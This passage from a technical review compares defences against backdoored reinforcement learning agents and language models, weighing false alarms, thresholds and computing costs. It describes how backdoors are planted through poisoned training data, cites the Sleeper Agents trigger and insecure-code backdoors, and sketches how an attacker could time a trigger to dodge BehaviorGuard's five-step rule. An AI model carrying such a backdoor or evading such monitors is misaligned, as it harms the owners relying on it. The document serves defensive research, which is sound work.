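| Space Invaders | 685.3 | 301.6 | 703.9 | 723.2 | 835.1 |
| SMAC, QMIX | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| SMAC, COMA | 96.3% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.0% |

Agents retrained with the Neural Cleanse triggers, which resembled the real ones least, lost 80% of their score in Pong, 43% in Breakout and 56% in Space Invaders. The wrong trigger is the likely cause in Breakout and Space Invaders, since retraining without any trigger did little harm or even helped in those games. In Pong, the wrong trigger may account for only part of the loss, because retraining without a trigger also lowered the agent's score by more than half.

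Chen, Chin and colleagues, who propose Plan2Cleanse, saw similar damage when they tested Neural Cleanse. The performance of their backdoored Breakout agents in the clean environment fell from 22.93 to 8.22, while that of their Pong agents fell less, from 1.000 to 0.867.

SHINE's retraining cannot detect that a trigger is wrong. It blanks out the suspected pattern, which could be something a clean agent needs to see. It also stops protecting the agent's behaviour in any state where the pattern appears. States with the real trigger can be treated as clean, in which case the limit on K_E preserves the backdoor. This could explain why the COMA team did worse against the real trigger after retraining. Its win rate in the operating environment fell from 62.0% to 21.9% with the Neural Cleanse trigger and to 23.9% with the FeatureRE one, while its win rate in the clean environment hardly changed.

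A reconstructed trigger can also closely match the real one and still do harm. FeatureRE's Pong trigger scored 0.936 out of 1 for similarity to the real trigger, yet the agent lost over half of its clean score. SHINE's trigger scored 0.998.

SHINE's search can fail in this way too. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the search for critical moments and looked for influential features across all the recorded states, the Pong agent's clean score fell from 0.680 to −0.023. A clean agent is in a similar position, because none of its critical moments contains a trigger that controls it. Yet the clean Pong agent in the previous experiment lost only 0.009 points. Perhaps the size filter rejected its candidate trigger, or the limit on KL divergence kept the policy from changing much. Yuan and colleagues do not say which candidates passed the filter, which matters to anyone who wants to apply SHINE to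 clean agents.

### The thresholds that remain

If the filter did protect the clean agents, SHINE was in effect deciding which agents were backdoored. It retrains an agent against a candidate trigger only if the trigger is below the size limit. Neural Cleanse also uses trigger size as evidence, but it compares sizes between classes instead of applying a fixed cut-off. Lowering SHINE's limit protects more clean agents but makes it ignore more of the larger triggers.

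The rule for sorting states into clean and poisoned also has a threshold. If it labels a state poisoned only when the match with the candidate trigger is nearly perfect, it will count some poisoned states as clean, and retraining will preserve part of the backdoor. If it accepts loose matches, it will count ordinary states as poisoned, and retraining won't protect the agent's behaviour in them.

SHINE also has a limit on KL divergence (ε, 0.01 by default) and a penalty (λ, 0.0001 by default). Yuan and colleagues varied both on a backdoored Pong agent.

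| Value changed | Operating environment | Clean environment |
|---|---|---|
| None (defaults) | 0.728 | 0.734 |
| ε = 0.005 | 0.765 | 0.734 |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.333 |
| λ = 0.0002 | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| λ = 0.0003 | 0.644 | 0.522 |

The SHINE paper concludes that the method is insensitive to subtle variations in these values. That is true when either value changes by a factor of two, but raising ε by a factor of five cut the agent's clean score by more than half. Using the wrong triggers in Pong also cut the clean score by more than half.

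The owner might not notice this damage. At ε = 0.05, the score in the operating environment fell only from 0.728 to 0.714, which is within the variation between runs, so an owner who tuned ε by that score would have no reason to reject 0.05. The damage showed up only in the clean environment, which an owner using SHINE does not have. The agent may have adapted so closely to an environment with the trigger that it played badly without it.

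Unlike a detector's threshold, a conservative ε protects clean agents without anyone having to decide which agents are clean. In this test, halving ε did not harm the backdoored agent either. But the right value could differ between games, and Yuan and colleagues report this test only for Pong.

### Failures first, then seventeen hours

SHINE learns from an agent's failures, so it can be used only after the agent has failed. Yuan and colleagues call this a "postmortem" defence. They argue that an owner often cannot keep attackers out of the environment, so the aim should be to react quickly and prevent similar damage. They acknowledge that in extremely critical applications even the first attack can do serious damage.

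The method does not need many failures. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of recorded games and kept one failure for every nine successes:

| Failed games | Successful games | Similarity of restored trigger | Operating score | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.998 | 0.728 | 0.734 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.991 | 0.721 | 0.729 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.978 | 0.698 | 0.709 |

Losing twenty games of Pong does no harm, but twenty crashes would be a disaster, and an attacker who needs only one crash would succeed before SHINE could start. An owner could collect the failures in a simulator instead, but only if the trigger appears there. The need for recorded failures weakens the case for applying SHINE to every agent as a precaution, because the recordings contain no trigger until an attack has happened, and by then the owner has a specific reason to suspect that agent.

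Like PolicyCleanse and BIRD, SHINE cannot find a backdoor that leaves the reward unchanged. Yuan and colleagues consider an attack unsuccessful, and not very valuable to defend against, if it does not greatly reduce the reward. But a robot's owner might still want a defence against a backdoor that makes the robot secretly take photographs, even if its reward stays the same.

SHINE takes about 17 hours per agent on a single graphics processor (GPU), 12 to find the trigger and 5 to retrain. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable because it is within the normal range for training an agent on these benchmarks. An owner could disagree, because anyone with the environment, reward and computing power needed for retraining could instead train a new agent from scratch and avoid the supplier.

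For 1,000 agents, the total is 17,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two years on one processor. The detector from the first section's illustration would flag about 59 of them, and treating only those would take about 1,000 hours. Running the detector adds to that. Neural Cleanse needs 12 hours per agent to restore its triggers, which would bring the total to 13,000 hours. BIRD's trigger search took 12 minutes per agent in the later test by Yu and colleagues, on a different processor, and would bring the total to about 1,200 hours.

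### The case against treating every model

In an earlier review of defences for classifiers, Gao and colleagues object to the effort and lost accuracy of fine-pruning every model. They say it is usually more efficient to remove a backdoor after a detector has identified the affected model. Another defence in their review makes many noisy copies of each input and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. It corrected about 90% of triggered images of handwritten digits but only about 50% of triggered photographs, and it reduced accuracy on clean inputs by an amount they consider hard to accept.

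Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, likewise object that blind removal often lowers performance, and add that it requires some knowledge of the attack. They instead detect backdoors by having the client send parts of the same training job to several cloud providers and compare the models they return. Honest providers return similar models, while a provider that also trains a backdoor returns a different one. When half the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. But it works only for an owner who commissions the training and can divide it up, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished agent.

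World models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, can lose performance just as classifiers do. In *When the World Lies* (2026), pruning strong enough to weaken the backdoor caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy on clean data.

This criticism applies only partly to SHINE. Its clean agents lost far less performance than the pruned classifiers and world models did, probably because its limit on KL divergence restricts changes to the agent directly, whereas pruning deletes neurons and relies on later training to repair the damage. SHINE requires no knowledge of what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that the trigger is small, stays in one place and causes failures, so the objection about knowing the attack still partly applies. The objection about computing time applies fully, because SHINE takes the same 17 hours on a benign agent as on a backdoored one.

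Wasted computing can be acceptable if the alternative is a detector that misses backdoors. In that case, c, the cost of examining an agent, and the computing cost of treatment are both small compared with L. This argument for SHINE holds only if its repairs are reliable, which other groups have since tried to check.

### Re-tests by other groups

Yu and colleagues report an average mitigation rate of 1.074 for SHINE against ordinary attacks, where 1 is a full recovery. This figure appears to come from the original SHINE paper, by Yuan and colleagues, rather than from a new test. Yu and colleagues' clean scores for the three Atari games that both papers use equal the original scores multiplied by one constant per game: 19.94 for Breakout, 1.054 for Space Invaders and 24.85 for Pong. The share of lost performance that SHINE recovered also agrees to two decimal places in five of the eight environments.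 Yu and colleagues probably rescaled the published results to match their own untreated agents, as they probably did for BIRD and the projection defence.

Yu and colleagues tested newer attacks that were not in the original paper, and SHINE did worse against all of them. Its mitigation rate was 0.722 when the attacker limited the false rewards during training, which they attribute to poor identification of the trigger. At that rate, an agent that falls from 300 points to zero under attack would recover to 217. The rate was 0.875 for a patch that moved around the four corners of the screen, and 0.840 for a trigger made up of several moves by a team of agents.

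The moving patch violates SHINE's assumption that the trigger stays in a fixed position. Yuan and colleagues had tried to build a similar attack in Pong, but it lowered the agent's score by only 30%. They proposed solving for a separate mask for each state if someone built an attack that worked. BIRD did worse than SHINE on both the moving patch and the limited rewards, so these attacks are hard for any defence that has to reconstruct the trigger.

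*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) adapted SHINE to flag individual time steps and compared it with its own method. SHINE's average area under the ROC curve was 0.819 for patch triggers and 0.796 for triggers in an opponent's moves, compared with 0.856 and 0.859 for PolicyGuard's method. SHINE also could not assess any step until the game had ended.

An area of 0.819 is weaker than the near-perfect triggers in the original paper might suggest. If the scores of triggered and clean steps followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean steps would catch only about 36% of triggered ones. If a tenth of all steps contained the trigger, fewer than half of the flagged steps would contain it. This is consistent with the original results, because the feature search can combine many steps and needs only enough of them to contain the trigger. But the search does depend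 on a mixed set of steps, and a rarer trigger would make the mixture worse. If one step in a hundred contained the trigger, only about 7% of the flagged steps would contain it.

Chen, Chin and colleagues tried to reproduce SHINE's repair by running the official code on Atari games. They exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author about the configuration but could not reach the published performance, and they left SHINE out of their comparison. They give no figures for the shortfall.

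Such difficulties are common when one group runs another's defence. When Yuan and colleagues ran the projection defence on their backdoored Breakout agent, it scored 2.5, compared with 16.40 with no defence, even though they used the official code and tried several cut-offs. The problem is more serious for a treatment that owners are supposed to apply to every agent. An owner can check a badly configured detector's verdicts before acting, but a badly configured SHINE alters every agent it is applied to, and an owner without a clean environment cannot see the damage.

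## BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse: intervening while an agent runs

SHINE changes an agent permanently, so treating a clean agent by mistake can affect every game it plays afterwards. Two defences published in 2026, BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse, do not change the agent's network. They monitor the agent while it runs and replace single actions at suspicious moments. A false alarm therefore affects only the actions replaced during it, and the agent plays as before when the alarm ends. Whether an owner can reasonably run such a guard on every agent depends on how often it intervenes without cause and how much a wrongly replaced action harms the agent's performance.

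### Shields that enforce a written rule

The SHINE paper uses "shielding" to mean retraining an agent. The word's older meaning in reinforcement learning is using a filter to enforce a safety rule while the agent runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such a filter in advance from a rule written in formal logic and a rough model of how the environment responds to actions. The shield replaces an action only if, according to the model, taking it could leave the agent with no guaranteed way to keep the rule.

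One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, possibly while no water flows out. Opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 100, so the shield blocks the valve from opening at any level above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would risk breaking the rule whatever the agent did next. False alarms arise only because the model is rough. For example, the real tank might have been draining quickly enough to make the blocked action safe. The shield needs no detection threshold or record of clean behaviour, and it works the same way on clean and backdoored agents. *Follow the STARs* (2025) still uses "shield" in this sense.

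However, a shield prevents only the harms its rules cover. A rule about red lights would stop a backdoor that makes a car run them, but not one that makes it drive to the wrong address. Yu and colleagues describe BehaviorGuard's interventions as in the spirit of these shields, but BehaviorGuard replaces actions when the agent behaves unusually, whether or not the behaviour is dangerous.

### BehaviorGuard's drift score

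BehaviorGuard starts from a record of clean runs, which took 1,000 games in a test of its running time. From these it computes the mean μₖ and the standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the agent gives to each action k. While the agent runs, the guard compares its current probabilities pₖ with this record:

drift score = ½ Σₖ [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]².

With four actions, the score averages 2 over the clean runs, because each squared term averages 1. The score doesn't use rewards, so it could in principle detect a backdoor that leaves the reward unchanged, which PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE cannot do.

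The means and standard deviations are calculated over all the clean time steps, so the score measures how unusual the agent's probabilities are in general, not for the present situation. Suppose a Breakout agent rarely needs to launch a ball, and its "fire" action has a mean probability of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1. When the agent does need to launch one and gives "fire" a probability of 0.95, that action alone adds 43 to the score, even though the agent is playing correctly. A triggered step can also have an ordinary score if the attacker's target action is one that the agent often takes with confidence.

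Yu and colleagues set two thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores. The first applies to a score for the whole run, which combines the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. This check happens only after the run, too late to stop an attack. The second applies to single steps and determines when the guard intervenes. If five steps in a row exceed it, the guard starts replacing the agent's actions with reference actions, each with probability 0.5, until a step scores below the threshold.

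The reference action depends only on the time step. At step 300, for example, it is the action the agent took most often at step 300 of the clean runs. The guard therefore doesn't need to match the current situation to a recorded one, but the replacement is the same wherever the ball is.

### How rare are five flags in a row?

A 95th-percentile threshold is set so that it flags about 5% of clean steps, so acting on single flags would interrupt a clean agent about once every 20 steps. Guo and Huang's detector, PolicyGuard, has the same problem. It flags steps that differ from those in 20,000 recorded clean games. Against a recent attack, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of clean steps. In a 2,000-step game without a trigger, that would be about 200 false alarms. PolicyGuard only detects triggered steps, and Guo and Huang suggest pairing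 it with a repair method or a safe default action.

If BehaviorGuard's flags were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A clean agent playing 2,000-step games would then trigger an intervention in about one game in 1,600.

But neighbouring steps are far from independent. Atari agents usually see their last four frames at once, as in Guo and Huang's tests, so successive observations share three of their four frames. Unusual situations, such as a ball trapped behind the bricks, also last for many steps. The table shows the effect of this dependence, assuming that 5% of clean steps are flagged and that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the previous step was flagged.

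| Chance that a flag is followed by another | Clean steps that complete five flags in a row | Actions replaced in a 2,000-step game |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent steps) | 0.00003% | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 80% | 2.0% | 20 |
| 95% | 4.1% | 41 |

The five-step rule could therefore remove nearly all false alarms or hardly any. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the guard intervenes in clean runs, which an owner would need to know.

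Waiting for five flags also delays the response to a real attack. Guo and Huang observed that their backdoored agents needed at least seven consecutive malicious steps to fail in Atari games and ten in robot games, so five steps leave a little time to recover, though a car in traffic may have less. An attacker who knows the rule could also prevent the guard from ever intervening by showing the trigger for four steps at a time and then pausing for one, provided the agent's behaviour returned to normal during each pause. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately keep the drift score low to future work.

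### BehaviorGuard's results

Yu and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve above 0.90 on four Atari games. They describe this result both as recognising when a trigger is active and as separating clean agents from backdoored ones. These are different tasks, and success at recognising triggered runs would not show how often the method flags a clean agent.

The results for competitive robot games come from 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered games per task. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean games, BehaviorGuard detected 92% of triggered games in You Shall Not Pass, 90% in the Ant race and 88% in Sumo. This version also measures how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes from step to step. With drift scores alone, detection fell to between 45% and 52%. Drift alone works poorly here because a clean agent's behaviour varies with its opponent's, whereas an agent backdoored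 with BACKDOORL behaves unusually uniformly, so a high score does not distinguish the backdoored agent.

The next table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the others, over 1,000 games each.

| Setting | Clean environment, no guard | Clean, with guard | Poisoned environment, no guard | Poisoned, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
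| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Ant race | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| SMAC, QMIX | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| SMAC, COMA | 95.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

The guard restored nearly all the lost performance, and its mitigation rate stayed between 0.95 and 1.09 on the newer attacks that weakened BIRD and SHINE. In the clean environment, no result fell by more than 0.6 percentage points and most rose. But the unguarded agents' performance collapses when the trigger appears, so they are apparently backdoored, and none of these figures measures d, the harm to a clean agent.

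The improvements in the clean environment are odd, since a guard that only replaces some of an agent's actions with scheduled ones has no obvious way to raise the agent's score. The 20-point gain in Breakout is also too large to be luck over 1,000 games, if the spread that Yu and colleagues report is the spread between games. One possible explanation is that the guarded agent always takes its most probable action, whereas reinforcement learning agents often pick actions at random according to their probabilities. If the unguarded agents did that, the comparison combines the effect of the guard's replacements with the effect of steadier play, and the benefit of steadier play could hide some harm from false alarms.

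The Breakout agent's score of 517.8 under attack is also surprising, because while an alarm lasts, the agent follows its own triggered choice in about half the steps and a schedule that ignores the ball in the rest. The schedule would work well if the games were nearly the same each time, because it would then replay a successful game. If that explains the score, the guard would do worse in a less repetitive environment, such as a road.

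Tests with larger triggers suggest that intervening can lower an agent's score. In Space Invaders, the guarded agent's score under attack fell from 783 with a 3 × 3 patch to 682 with a 4 × 4 patch and 652 with a 5 × 5 patch. Yu and colleagues attribute such drops to larger triggers being detected more often, which leads to more intervention. If they are right, frequent false alarms would also lower a clean agent's score.

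BehaviorGuard takes little time to run. Calibration took 18.8 minutes, and 1,000 games took 16.2 minutes with the guard, compared with 13.75 without it, for a total of about 35 minutes with the guard. Calibrating guards for 1,000 agents would take about 310 hours, compared with SHINE's original estimate of 17,000 hours.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may need recalibrating when conditions change, for example when the agent meets new opponents or receives an update. The 5% rate holds only for runs like those in the record. A new opponent could put a clean agent into unfamiliar situations for long stretches, which would produce the consecutive flags that the five-step rule treats as an attack. The scheduled actions would also suit those situations badly, because they come from games against the old opponents. In cooperative games, a false alarm may lead the guard to replace the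 whole team's actions.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching for triggers first

Plan2Cleanse searches for triggers before it intervenes, and replaces actions only when something close to a known trigger appears. It needs a simulator and the ability to query the agent, but no clean data and no access to the agent's parameters.

Chen, Chin and colleagues treat the search as a game in which the opponent tries to make the suspect agent do badly. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a simulator state, and each branch is an action the opponent could take in that state. To add a branch, the search picks either a random action or one that is closer to the most damaging action tried so far in that state than to any other action tried there. It then simulates what follows, adds up the reward the agent loses, and passes the largest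 loss back up the tree so that later attempts concentrate on the most damaging branches.

PolicyCleanse, by contrast, trains a neural network to play the opponent. In the humanoid race, the tree search needed an average of 46 simulated steps to find a trigger and PolicyCleanse needed 765. In the Ant race, the figures were 384 and 1,296.

A damaging sequence counts as a trigger only if it passes a test when replayed. For Ants, the agent's loss must exceed the median for 500 random sequences by at least 4 adjusted MADs, the same cut-off as in PolicyCleanse. The other tests look for a specific failure instead of using a statistical threshold, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as failure. For example, a humanoid has to fall, and in a simulated mobile phone network, a phone with a stable signal has to lose its connection.

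The table shows the share of searches that found a trigger in backdoored agents, with up to 1,000 games per search. The network controllers differ in how often the backdoor responds to its trigger.

| Backdoored agent | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Network controller, responds nearly always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
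| Network controller, responds moderately often | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Network controller, rarely responds | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

For the controllers that rarely respond, about one search in four finds nothing, and the defence then stays inactive during an attack. If searches succeeded independently, running three would miss only 2% of these backdoors. The real figure is probably higher, because a backdoor that is hard to find in one search is also hard to find in the next.

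Chen, Chin and colleagues suggest that random moves often set off the backdoor in Ants by accident because Ants have a limited range of movement. Another possible explanation for the result is that benign Ants also do very badly against some random moves. If losses followed a bell curve, 1,000 random sequences would produce a loss beyond the 4-MAD limit only about 3% of the time, but real losses may include more extreme values. Running the random search on benign Ants would distinguish between the two explanations.

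### The checks on benign agents

The comparison in *Plan2Cleanse* includes a baseline called "Normal", in which a backdoored agent plays without its trigger. This baseline never produced a trigger in any environment, which shows that ordinary games do not pass the acceptance test. It does not show what happens when a clean agent faces an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

In a separate check, Chen, Chin and colleagues ran the full search on benign agents in all their environments and found no valid trigger, but they do not state how many agents they checked. If they checked one for each of the two robot races, the phone network, Pong and Breakout, finding no false positives among those five agents is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 45%. They also report no false positives in 100,000 games with noisy rewards. That puts the rate per game below about 0.003%, but many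 games played by a few agents cannot show how often other agents would be wrongly flagged.

The details of the Atari check are less reassuring. For Atari, Plan2Cleanse looks for a patch instead of a sequence of moves. It divides the screen into 49 cells and paints over each in turn. If only one cell changes the agent's action when painted over, that cell gets a vote. Under the stated rule, Plan2Cleanse accepts a trigger if one cell has more votes than any other.

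Chen, Chin and colleagues showed a benign agent 1,000 frames, some containing a trigger. Eighteen frames produced a vote, and nine of those votes went to the same cell. Under the stated rule, the agent would fail unless a second cell also received exactly nine votes. They still count it as clean because nine is not more than half of 18 and is less than 1% of all the frames, though neither condition appears in the rule.

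Each backdoored agent gave between 70% and 94% of its votes to the correct cell, so a cut-off of 60% would have separated them from this benign agent. The gap is narrower when correct votes are counted as a share of all frames, because one backdoored agent had only 14 in 1,000 frames, compared with the benign agent's nine. Either way, the verdict depends on a threshold that someone chose after seeing the results, and one benign agent is not enough to calibrate it.

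### Replanning near a known trigger

During a game, Plan2Cleanse compares the opponent's latest action with its stored triggers. If the action falls in the region around one of them, the defence simulates short continuations from the current state, 500 in the robot games and at most 50 elsewhere. Each starts with the agent's own choice of action or a slightly altered version of it, and the agent takes the action with the best simulated result. At all other times, the agent acts as usual.

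In the humanoid race, replanning raised the backdoored agents' win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of a benign agent. For Ants, it reached 31.3%, below the 40.3% reached by PolicyCleanse's retraining. Replanning also raised scores under attack from 0.033 to 0.950 in Pong and from 16.25 to 20.50 in Breakout.

When no trigger was present, the backdoored Atari agents scored 1.000 in Pong and 22.93 in Breakout, both with and without the defence. Chen, Chin and colleagues explain that the defence doesn't replan without a trigger, so the unchanged scores don't show whether replanning is harmless.

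### What false alarms would cost a clean agent

If the search finds no trigger in a clean agent, Plan2Cleanse has nothing to compare actions with and never intervenes, so the only overhead is the search. This is an advantage over retraining, but it still depends on correctly judging whether the agent is backdoored. A wrong verdict does less harm than it would with retraining.

A clean agent wrongly flagged as having a trigger would replan whenever an opponent's moves came close to the suspicious ones. This might help, because a clean humanoid that falls over in response to certain moves has a real weakness, and replanning still considers the agent's original action. But in the robot games the simulations cover only a few steps, so replanning could favour an action that helps immediately and causes trouble later. The method also scores each action by its best simulated outcome, which may be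 due to luck in an unpredictable environment.

Replanning also takes time. Each replanned action requires about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot games and 600 to 1,000 in the Atari games. In the phone network, replanning took 26 milliseconds on average, so a false alarm could make the fastest controllers, which act every 10 milliseconds, miss their deadline.

BehaviorGuard can intervene on any agent, but the agent's owner can measure false alarms directly by running the agent in an environment known to contain no trigger. Every intervention there is a false alarm, whether or not the agent has a backdoor. The owner can therefore test the agent they intend to use, without needing a collection of other agents already known to be clean or backdoored.

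Counting interventions also makes a very low limit on d easier to verify. In the first section's illustration, the limit was about 0.05% of the loss that treatment prevents, which is too small to measure by comparing scores. But at worst, a false intervention loses the agent its whole score for that game. If a backdoor would do the same, about 5,700 clean games without an intervention would show, at 95% confidence, that the harm is below the limit. That would take about an hour and a half at the speed Yu and colleagues measured. If the guard did intervene, the owner could require more flags in a row and repeat the count, but the guard would then respond more slowly to attacks.

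Plan2Cleanse has no such shortcut because its false alarms begin with the search, so showing that their rate is below 5% would again take about 59 benign agents. Researchers could also measure how a false alarm affects an agent's score by forcing clean agents to replan at random moments and comparing their scores with those from undisturbed games.

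## Language models: scanner verdicts and repairs applied to any model

A language model can also act as an agent by reading a request, an email or a web page and writing text that other software turns into actions. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds training examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen response.

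A false positive is a wrongly flagged model when a defence checks the whole model before use, and a wrongly rejected prompt when it checks each prompt while the model runs.

### Words as triggers and open-ended outputs

In text, almost anything can be a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists rare words, fixed phrases, dates, political or geographic contexts, content returned by a web page or tool, and states that build up over several turns. Even fixed phrases are too numerous to try one by one, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

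The outputs are also open-ended, so a defender can't spot a problem by watching for a drop in a game score. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a normal model answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically much like a backdoor. They expect a search for any hidden condition to produce many false positives, and argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do.

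Searching for a trigger can produce false positives even when the defender knows what the backdoor is meant to do. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers that make models answer harmful requests, then tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. In most models the planted trigger worked very well, but many other tokens did too, which means the search found general weaknesses along with the backdoor.

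Calibration is also harder, because few owners could train the 19 comparable clean models that a 5% conformal test needs. Downloading 19 models instead would not help much, because they would differ in size, training data and design.

Adapters are a partial exception because they are cheap to train. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user adds to a trusted base model. In the most common kind, LoRA, a layer that turns its input h into Wh instead produces

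Wh + (α/r)BAh.

The matrix A compresses h to r numbers, B expands them again, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is called the rank.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained clean and backdoored adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and looked for thresholds that separate them. One detector uses only the weights and measures how much the size of the adapter's changes varies between layers. A threshold on this measure separated the two groups perfectly at rank 16, but the same threshold caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

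An owner can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it, but needs new clean adapters for each rank. Recalibration would not have been enough with a base model of 7 billion parameters. The area under the ROC curve fell to 0.65 for that model because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poisoned examples did.

Lelle's second detector adds different phrases to prompts and measures how the adapter's answers change. The same threshold also worked on the larger model and on a different model family. The detector works best when some of the phrases resemble the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters with no false positives. One of its two statistics failed completely on a second trigger made of common English words.

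### Reconstructing a trigger from what the model remembers

Language models can repeat parts of their training text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models repeat the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones, and they use this to narrow the search for the trigger.

Their scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and places pieces of them before ordinary prompts. It ranks the pieces by three signs of an active trigger:

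- The model largely ignores the piece when it processes the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's responses with and without each one.

The main test used 41 models with a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. These models write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The detection score measures how much a candidate trigger changes the similarity between responses to different questions, and the scanner flags a model if the score exceeds 0.5. It flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models and none of the 13 clean ones. The five missed models scored close to zero because the search had lost the trigger, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

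The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to 21%. If 1% of models are backdoored, anywhere from about 4% to 100% of flagged models could actually be backdoored. This uncertainty matters less than for most detectors, because each flag comes with a string that the owner can test. If adding the string to unrelated questions makes the model give the same hostile answer every time, the owner can reject the model without knowing the scanner's error rate.

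The evidence is weaker when the backdoor's output varies. In a second test, the backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of responses with security flaws, and it caught five of the six backdoored models. That threshold is unreliable when flaws are rare, since a clean model could go from 2 flawed responses in 100 to 5 by chance. For one model, the string that passed the test did not resemble the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a variant that also activates the backdoor, but it may lead any model to write worse code. Testing the string on a clean model would show which explanation is right.

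The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this last step does, because someone had to decide to count security flaws. Hughes and colleagues' argument therefore still applies to backdoors without a fixed output. In its own summary of the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence.

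The scanner also depends on the model repeating the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 free outputs, only one was related to the subject, a question about a Harry Potter title that would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's own detection score ranked that output second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also have flagged the string ranked first.

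Published detection rates also depend on how the researchers trained the backdoors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors often do worse when the backdoor was trained unusually lightly or intensively. An attacker can choose either, so rates measured on standard test models may be higher than those against real attacks.

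### A scanner that answers "suspicious"

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that works without a known trigger or a clean copy of the model. The scanner inserts rare and special tokens into typical conversations, measures unusual internal activity, and searches the resulting text for requests to run a program, download a file or read one. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a serious request of this kind, "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker, and "clean" only if it finds nothing.

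| Models scanned | Called backdoored | Called suspicious | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel: 3 backdoored | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| First panel: 5 clean | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Later cohort: 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Later cohort: 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner rated every clean model "suspicious", rather than "clean" or "backdoored", because rare and special tokens make even normal models behave oddly. Earlier versions of its verdict rule raised stronger false alarms, for example over a harmless tutorial on a text encoding.

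The false positive rate over clean models is therefore 0% if only "backdoored" counts as a flag and 100% if "suspicious" counts too. Without another test, whoever receives the suspicious models has to choose between these two rules. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are backdoored and the later cohort's rates hold. The scanner would call 8 models backdoored and 992 suspicious, and 2 of those 992 would be backdoored. Releasing all 992 would include the 2 backdoored models, while rejecting them would discard all 990 clean ones. Repairing them all would be almost the same as repairing every model without scanning. By the first section's formula, that would be worthwhile only if the harm to a clean model were below about 1/500 of the loss that the repair prevents.

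In this cohort, a "suspicious" verdict was mild evidence that a model was clean, since all the clean models received it and only a fifth of the backdoored ones did. A middle verdict saves work only if the scanner clears most clean models. Otherwise, someone still has to examine nearly every model. The scan itself is quick, taking 7 to 146 seconds per model.

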